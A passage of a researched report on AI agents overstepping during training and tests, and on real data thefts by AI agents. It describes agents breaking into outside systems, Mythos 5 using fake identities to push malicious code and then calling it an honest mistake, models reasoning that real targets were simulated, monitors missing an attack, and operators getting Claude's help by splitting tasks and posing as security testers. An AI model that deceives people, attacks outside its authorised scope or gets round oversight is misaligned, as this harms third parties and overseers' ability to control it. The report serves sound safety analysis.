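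Wijk and colleagues could not determine what caused the agents' behaviour. OpenAI agreed to let them answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They could not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also could not run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

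The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove any information that was not already public. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The data on the attack itself became much more complete. The first set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the main message board. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the combined set. The figures for how many agents communicated and joined the attack are therefore reasonably well supported, even though OpenAI supplied the records.

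The interpretation of those records is less certain. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summaries may have made the agents' motives sound better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

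None of this work tested OpenAI's evidence about training. The investigators did not see the company's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. This access would make the comparison described above possible.

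### What OpenAI's usual safeguards would have changed

The agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Using the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software from one of OpenAI's products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Its technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to the setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another.

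A reduction of that size would be valuable, and it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on a model's instructions. But OpenAI does not give the original rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested. The wording "can drop" could describe either a typical result or the best one.

The remaining risk could be serious when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers had fallen by a factor of 100, from 700 to seven, the break-in might not have happened, because too few agents would have been left to build on each other's work. But it might still have happened, because a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. A test of agents working separately would not show which outcome was more likely.

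The result also has little bearing on deliberate espionage, because a spy who controlled a model would leave out instructions to stay within bounds. The behaviour of models without their usual safeguards is more relevant to that threat.

OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

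An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received a warning, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

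## Other cases of agents overstepping in training and testing

Other agents besides OpenAI's also attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) caught one of those models trying to plant malicious code in a public software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) also cites incidents involving models from Meta and Google. Agents took data in some of these cases, and in others they broke rules or deceived people without stealing anything.

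### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 old test transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's September review covers all four. Each happened during a CTF exercise from the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected, and the instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

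At least two of the incidents involved other people's data. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise because the names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it attacked the same company in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In the other two incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model broke into outside systems.

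Anthropic says all the models were still trying to solve their exercise. The bulk download therefore shows that an agent may take a real company's data when it mistakes the company for its target. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could tell which records a spy would want.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four again is a good sign, but four known cases are too few to show how many others the search might have missed.

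### The attempt to plant malicious code

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. The tenth run was one of 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left.

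Mythos 5 was assigned to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it failed to do this by permitted means and concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target installs, by submitting a change containing malicious code to a project that had no connection to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the agent then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, the developer in charge of it, to approve the change. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called it an honest mistake and tried to add the code again, stopping only when it ran out of tokens.

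The maintainer never accepted the change, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In another run, an agent tried to log in to a real developer's account, but neither organisation has confirmed that any of the attempts compromised a system. The incident therefore provides evidence about deception and attempted break-ins, but hardly any about data theft.

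UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. UK AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it accepts that its setup partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 attacked that network anyway in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum.

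These conditions explain how the agent could reach the maintainer, but they don't fully explain why it chose to. Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters were also off, rarely overstepped.

### Replaying the decision to attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Researchers can test whether this was an honest mistake by restarting the model from the same point many times, changing what it knows and counting how often it still attacks. A single run isn't enough because it doesn't show what the model would have done with better information.

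Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI edited the summary that the surrounding software produces when an agent's record grows too long. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and then made up to 16 further edits, which they call clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets or that an attack would affect real people. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation.

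Each replay gave the model up to 50 turns to continue. Another AI model simulated the results of the tested model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. For each model, the team ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for a total of 225. A replay counted as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The true attack rate could still be as low as about 86%, so the clarifications may have had a small effect. But if the model had been attacking because of an honest mistake, they should have had a large effect.

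The team then added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, but the direct order worked much better than facts about the target. The three-in-25 rate may overstate how often the model would ignore an operator's ban, because operators usually put such limits in the main instructions, not in a summary of earlier work.

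The team also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task with the same information, it attacked as often as before. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

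### Reasons that all point the same way

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and the team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, in 90% of the model's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model took this as a sign of a planted target, but many human developers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although its developer had released the model in June of that year.

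All the invalid arguments supported continuing the attack. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. The team had another model check whether new evidence could explain the change. In 18 of 25 replays, the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and it supported a link in only one.

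Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. The evidence fits this explanation, but it comes from what the model writes, which may not reflect what drives its actions. The replays also began mid-attack, so they measure whether a model will stop, which may differ from how readily it starts.

In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, models differed in how they responded to signs that they were on the real internet or lacked authorisation. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

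The internal research model continued the attack in most replays, so it may have been luck that it stopped in the original run. In that run it had looked the most responsible of the three, because it stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real.

### Newer models and the problem of recognising a test

To find out how often models start such an attack, the UK AISI team wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model had already failed several times. The targets it was allowed to attack were specified, and the supply-chain attack was always aimed at someone else. The results were:

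| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
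| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can understate the risk. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have delivered it. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when its record grew too long.

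The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, and Opus 5.5 also did not attack in the replays of the original incident. OpenAI's models showed no such improvement. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

A model that recognises a test can distort these figures in either direction. It may attack a target it would leave alone in reality because it thinks the target is simulated, which makes the test overstate the danger, or it may hold back because it thinks researchers are checking its behaviour, which makes the test understate it. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility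 in only 2% of runs.

Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test would not fully solve the problem, because models don't write down everything they suspect. When the team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of its behaviour, although the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

UK AISI therefore can't say whether the newer Claude models are safer or just better at spotting tests. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. It has some experimental support, since adding more training on good behaviour to RL reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but that test didn't measure how often a model attacks.

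Anthropic also built a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both organisations found that the newer models attack much less often, but the rates they measured for those models differ widely. The rates depend so much on the exercise that they are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

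The cause of Mythos 5's behaviour is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found some biased reasoning in records of RL runs, but the rate did not rise during training. This is evidence that RL did not directly reward biased reasoning, but it could still have made the model more willing to act on such reasoning.

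### Real websites and an earlier case from training

Most overstepping is less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts a further set of cases into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages
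- reaching data that required an access token or a fee

Only the last kind involves obtaining data, and getting past a fee may be much less serious than copying private files. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic has notified the agencies but has not named any of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its account. It believes the cases found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than its four break-ins.

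All the cases above come from testing or internal use, but *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one from RL training. Firewall alerts led the team to episodes in which an agent called ROME had made an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither.

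The researchers attribute this to RL, and their explanation is supported by the fact that the alerts coincided with particular training episodes. But the account is short, comes only from the developers and describes no stolen data. It is good evidence that an agent can overstep during training, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens or why.

### Which cases were thefts, and who noticed

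| Case | Phase | Assigned task | Data taken | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | RL training | Training tasks that required neither action | None described | Alibaba's firewall |
| Hugging Face | Testing, after warning signs in training | Attack one program through a specified flaw | Private code, benchmark files and credentials | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Opus 4.7 | Testing | Retrieve a flag | User data in bulk | Anthropic, in a later search |
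| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Testing | Retrieve a flag | Leaked login details, used to enter a database | Anthropic, in a later search |
| Mythos 5 and GitHub | Testing | Retrieve a flag | None found | UK AISI's security team |
| Claude on real websites | Testing and internal use | Various | Restricted data in one of four kinds of case | Anthropic |

The clearest thefts all happened in tests that told a model to hack something. This is partly because testers switch off safeguards for such tests, and partly because a model already attacking one system only has to choose the wrong target to commit a theft. The table can't show how common theft is in other work, because companies have searched hardest where they expected trouble. UK AISI has also gone back over its older tests, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has scanned about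 40,000 transcripts so far.

UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team relied on general network monitoring because it had no monitoring on the test itself. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, even though it had the transcripts and, by its account, Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

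Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents. Those that review a model's written reasoning after the event missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's arguments led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

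## Data theft by AI agents in real attacks

In other cases since 2025, people have asked AI agents to steal from real organisations, which nobody had done in the incidents above. The evidence on these attacks comes mostly from companies that sell AI models or security products, and each company sees only part of an operation. It is still the best evidence available on how real attackers divide the work between themselves and a model.

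### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

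The operators persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Claude complied partly because it lacked the context to tell what the tasks were for.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace and pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations per second, but it does not define a unit of work. Two examples in the report allow a rough check:

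| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first scan to exploring the network from inside | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 1% to 14% |
| From logging in to a database to a summary of its contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1% to 14% |

These shares are broadly in line with Anthropic's estimate, but they leave out the time people spent building the software and choosing targets.

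People can make most of the important decisions in a small share of the time. In this campaign, they chose the organisations to attack, approved the move from scanning to active exploitation and the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. The estimate of 80% to 90% therefore shows how much labour the group saved, but not whether Claude could have run the campaign without people.

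At one technology company, Claude searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted its findings by intelligence value, which is the part of the attack most relevant to espionage. None of the simulated thefts tested this ability to judge the value of data, and Anthropic does not report how good Claude's choices were. In the database example, Claude downloaded the results before the operator approved the final exfiltration targets, so the approval may have determined what the group kept more than what it copied.

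Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, and newer models have since completed much harder attacks on practice networks. A false claim about the importance of a stolen document is harder to catch than a false password, which fails as soon as someone tries it, because the claim may go unnoticed until a person reads the document.

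Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. It names no victims and gives no total for the data taken. It found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so Anthropic may not have seen the longer-term spying.

### Four reports from autumn 2026

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how several agents worked together to steal credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. ITPro reports that the agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, and that the operation obtained thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, Google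 considered only the agents' speed and independence new, not the techniques they used.

On 14 September, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the agency's president, Francisco Pérez Bes, as saying that the agent used a "known language model". The agent scanned generic files and logged in, then found a vulnerability in the application that let it change personal data and access invoices. The agency was still investigating, but it described the agent as an instrument for linking the phases of the attack, which implies that a person used it deliberately.

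The security company Symantec found an AI agent by setting up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent looked for other people's AI models to run on, which saved its operators money and hid their identity. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools, some for stealing databases and credentials. The honeypot captured the instructions but did not run the tools. The instructions are therefore good evidence of what someone wanted the agent to do, but they don't confirm that it stole anything.

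Google described an attack system called exploit_agent in the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that the system compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Victims' data on the attackers' server appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto does not report how many break-ins succeeded or what kind of data the server held.

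### The later cases closest to espionage

Two other investigations from the same autumn involve more plausible espionage targets. In both, the attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents in security tests.

EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes attacks in which people chose the AI's targets and goals, sometimes supplied research, and could step in during an operation. Unit 42 is the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the title of its own report, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), suggests that the AI worked alone. The attackers ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten of them.

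At a US teachers' union, the agents reached staff password data, about 31,000 contacts and more than a million member records, although Unit 42 could not confirm that they copied every record. At a semiconductor company, investigators found unauthorised administrator accounts and a login token that would have let the attackers keep their access. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign gathered intelligence in connection with China, but has not confirmed that the Chinese government was involved.

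The attackers also overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards organisation. A spy would normally avoid such a visible change, so either this operation had another purpose or the agent was careless.

*China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the small security company VULONE, describes a separate operator who ran 66 operations in about three weeks. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's legislature, Indonesia's state intelligence agency and many companies. VULONE found that 48 operations gained some access and that six of those gained full control of a machine, though access to one machine at a ministry does not mean access to its secrets. Despite the targets, VULONE concluded that the operator was after money and found no evidence of state sponsorship.

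The operation used an estimated 36.7 billion tokens, or about 560 million per target if the estimate covers all 66 operations. The per-target figure is more than five times the 100 million tokens allowed for each attempt on The Last Ones, so real attackers may use many more tokens on a target than some tests allow.

### Who did what

| Case | Who chose the target | What the agent did alone | Data taken | How it came to light | Source |
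|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Operators | Most work between approvals, including sorting the data | Credentials and internal data from a handful of organisations | Anthropic detected the misuse of Claude | Anthropic |
| Credential theft | A person chose the first victim; unclear for the rest | Scanning, troubleshooting and collecting credentials | Thousands of credentials | Investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit | Google |
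| Spanish breach | Not disclosed | Logged in and found a flaw | Invoices accessed, personal data altered | Breach notification to the agency | AEPD, quoted by Muncaster |
| Symantec's agent | The agent, by design | No completed attack confirmed | None confirmed | Honeypot | Symantec, reported by Poireault |
| exploit_agent | Apparently the operator, at least by type of website | Found flaws, wrote attacks and launched them | Unspecified data from victims | Unprotected server | Google |
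| Unit 42's Cairn case | Operators | Assigned tasks, with people able to step in | Access to over a million records; full extent of copying unknown | Not disclosed in the press account; Cairn's own logs documented it | Unit 42 |
| VULONE's Cairn case | Apparently the operator | Attack tasks sent out from one server | Credentials; no overall total | Tip about an open server | VULONE |

In GTG-1002 and Unit 42's Cairn case, the two cases with the most detail about the human role, people decided whom to attack and why, and the agents did most of the technical work. It is unclear whether the Spanish case fits this pattern or the agent acted more independently, because nobody has disclosed what the operator did after starting it.

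### What each "first" counts

Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". A year later, Google announced the first fully automated one. Both claims can be true, because Google's covers only attacks that were fully automated.

Anthropic measured how much of the work AI did across a whole operation, from scanning to stealing data. People still approved the main steps, so the campaign was not fully automated by Google's standard, which was that no person was involved. But Google applied that standard to a shorter part of the attack. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing the attack and using it to gain access. That list does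 not include finding valuable data or getting it out, although the server also held scripts for exploring a compromised system.

Otto's description of an attack run "end-to-end" is therefore broader than Vanderlee's claim. Somebody also had to set up exploit_agent, give it access to language models and, apparently, point it at French websites.

Google had already used similar language in its September report, which Gizmodo quotes. The report described attackers building "highly autonomous systems" that could make decisions without human oversight. In the credential theft, however, a person had made the first break-in. Spain's "first" covers only personal data breaches in that country.

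The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had already found a way in and copied private files without a person directing them. Google's claim can therefore be true only of attacks that somebody intended. In the deliberate attacks documented so far, no agent has chosen its own target, broken in, selected valuable data and removed it without a person's involvement.

### General models, not purpose-trained attackers

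None of these accounts describes an agent trained by RL specifically to attack. The attackers used general-purpose models and added instructions, tools and software to coordinate them. GTG-1002 used Claude. The operators in Unit 42's Cairn case used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in 13 operations and two DeepSeek models in the other 12. The credential thief used a coding chatbot, and Symantec's agent was designed to run on whatever models it could hijack.

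Extra training by the attackers is hardest to rule out for exploit_agent, which combined commercial models with models on the attackers' own machines. The attackers could have trained a local model further, but neither Otto nor Information Age reports any sign of this.

General models are also trained with RL, but these cases can't show how much of the attackers' success came from that training. Attackers don't need to build an agent trained in a simulator to steal data, because a general model can already direct existing tools. Anthropic found that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude.

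### Speed and stealth

According to Otto, Google observed that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. This matters more for espionage than for most crime. Stealing passwords to sell may take only a few hours, but a spy following a government's negotiations may need access for months and can lose it as soon as someone notices.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a study of more than ten campaigns from July to September 2026, supports Google's observation. It found that the agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that the median gap between commands in these campaigns was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds, about 17 times shorter, when an agent was. The agents organised their commands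 under headings in every campaign and left notes explaining their reasoning in more than half. One agent planted malicious files in more than 40 places on a server in 26 minutes.

These signs come from agents that nobody had told to avoid detection, or that failed to, so they do not show that agents are inevitably easy to detect. The speed comes partly from how people use the agents, and one of the campaigns lasted 12 days. Many of the traces are also most useful to investigators who already have the attacker's scripts, which they may not get until long after the theft.

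The credential theft is a partial counterexample. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents' traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own cloud systems. But a person, not the agents, had broken into those systems, and the agents needed to look legitimate for only six hours.

Speed can also make stealth less important. A spy who wants one set of documents and does not need to return may only need an agent that finishes before anyone responds. Stealth matters more for long-term access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations. The hand-over in the GTG-1002 campaign suggests one way to combine speed with long-term access, in which an agent does the early work and other teams maintain the access.

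### What the public record misses

Investigators are less likely to discover quiet operations than noisy ones, so the known cases probably make AI agents look noisier than they are. For example, if investigators discovered 30 of 100 noisy operations but only 3 of 100 quiet ones, 30 of the 33 known cases (about 91%) would be noisy, even though only half of all the operations were.

Several of the cases became public because the attackers made mistakes that an intelligence agency might avoid. Loupia (2026), in *Google a repéré des pirates*, reports that Google found exploit_agent on a server its owners had left unprotected. VULONE's operator left files open to the internet for about two weeks, during which more than 19,000 addresses sent requests to the server.

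The way investigators identify attacks involving agents introduces a further bias. They look for signs such as rapid commands and written reasoning, so they could easily mistake a slow agent that leaves no written reasoning for a person. They could also mistake a person for an agent. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a theft of password data from a European government body with only "signs of agentic AI use". *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) uses the looser term "AI-powered", which could cover anything from writing malicious software to running the attack.

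The companies that publish these reports also gain from alarm. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings alongside Google's own AI defence product. Kapko's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' researchers warned in August that organisations were unprepared for what was coming. Anthropic's interests are more mixed, since it admits in its report that a hostile group misused its model but also argues that Claude is crucial for defence. These interests give the companies a reason to prefer words such as "autonomous" and "first", but do not show that the findings are false.

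Spain's data protection agency doesn't sell security products, but it has disclosed the least information. Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse told Muncaster that AI's abilities were overhyped and that organisations were struggling to understand the effect on their own systems.

OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary of news coverage of Google's September report. The report, the news articles and the entry all describe one company's findings, so counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

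### What governments can do

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that existing security rules assume human adversaries and will work poorly against software that can start and carry out attacks continuously. Their paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, *When AI Agents Attack*, recommends that the European Union monitor AI agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on advanced US models.

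The cases so far differ slightly from this description because people usually still set the goals. The biggest change is in how much one person can do. VULONE's single operator ran 66 operations, and Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group was behind its Cairn case. Csernatoni and Pawlak give a harmless parallel in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts. Authorities could still hold someone responsible for an attack, but that person may become harder to find.

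Monitoring can work. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by watching how people used its model, and then banned the accounts. Monitoring works much less well when attackers run a model themselves. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a group linked to China is suspected of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where the model's developer could not observe it. Governments would therefore also need monitoring on the networks that agents attack, and a way to combine what model developers, cloud companies and victims each see.

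The argument for reducing dependence on US models is mainly about defence. By July 2026, when Csernatoni and Pawlak were writing, a US export-control order had required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in practice disabled them for all customers. A European security team that relied on those models would have suddenly lost them, while the attackers in Unit 42's Cairn case, who used Chinese models, would not have been affected.

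Csernatoni and Pawlak also note that even the most advanced systems struggled with long-term planning, keeping track of their progress and recovering from errors. The autumn campaigns suggest that governments should not count on agents failing to recover from errors. Faisal describes an agent that tried five ways of gaining more privileges, moving to the next each time one failed.

AI defences may help with attacks that move too fast for people, but ordinary precautions alone would have prevented several of the break-ins. Unit 42 blamed its Cairn case on weak or default passwords, poor login checks and cloud services exposed to the internet. Spain's agency advises organisations to hold less data, limit access to it, fix vulnerabilities and review how quickly they respond.

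Fixing vulnerabilities quickly is becoming more urgent because each update can show attackers what was wrong. Otto reports that two flaws were fixed on 21 October and that hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, but one working attack was enough to put an organisation at risk if it had not yet installed the update.
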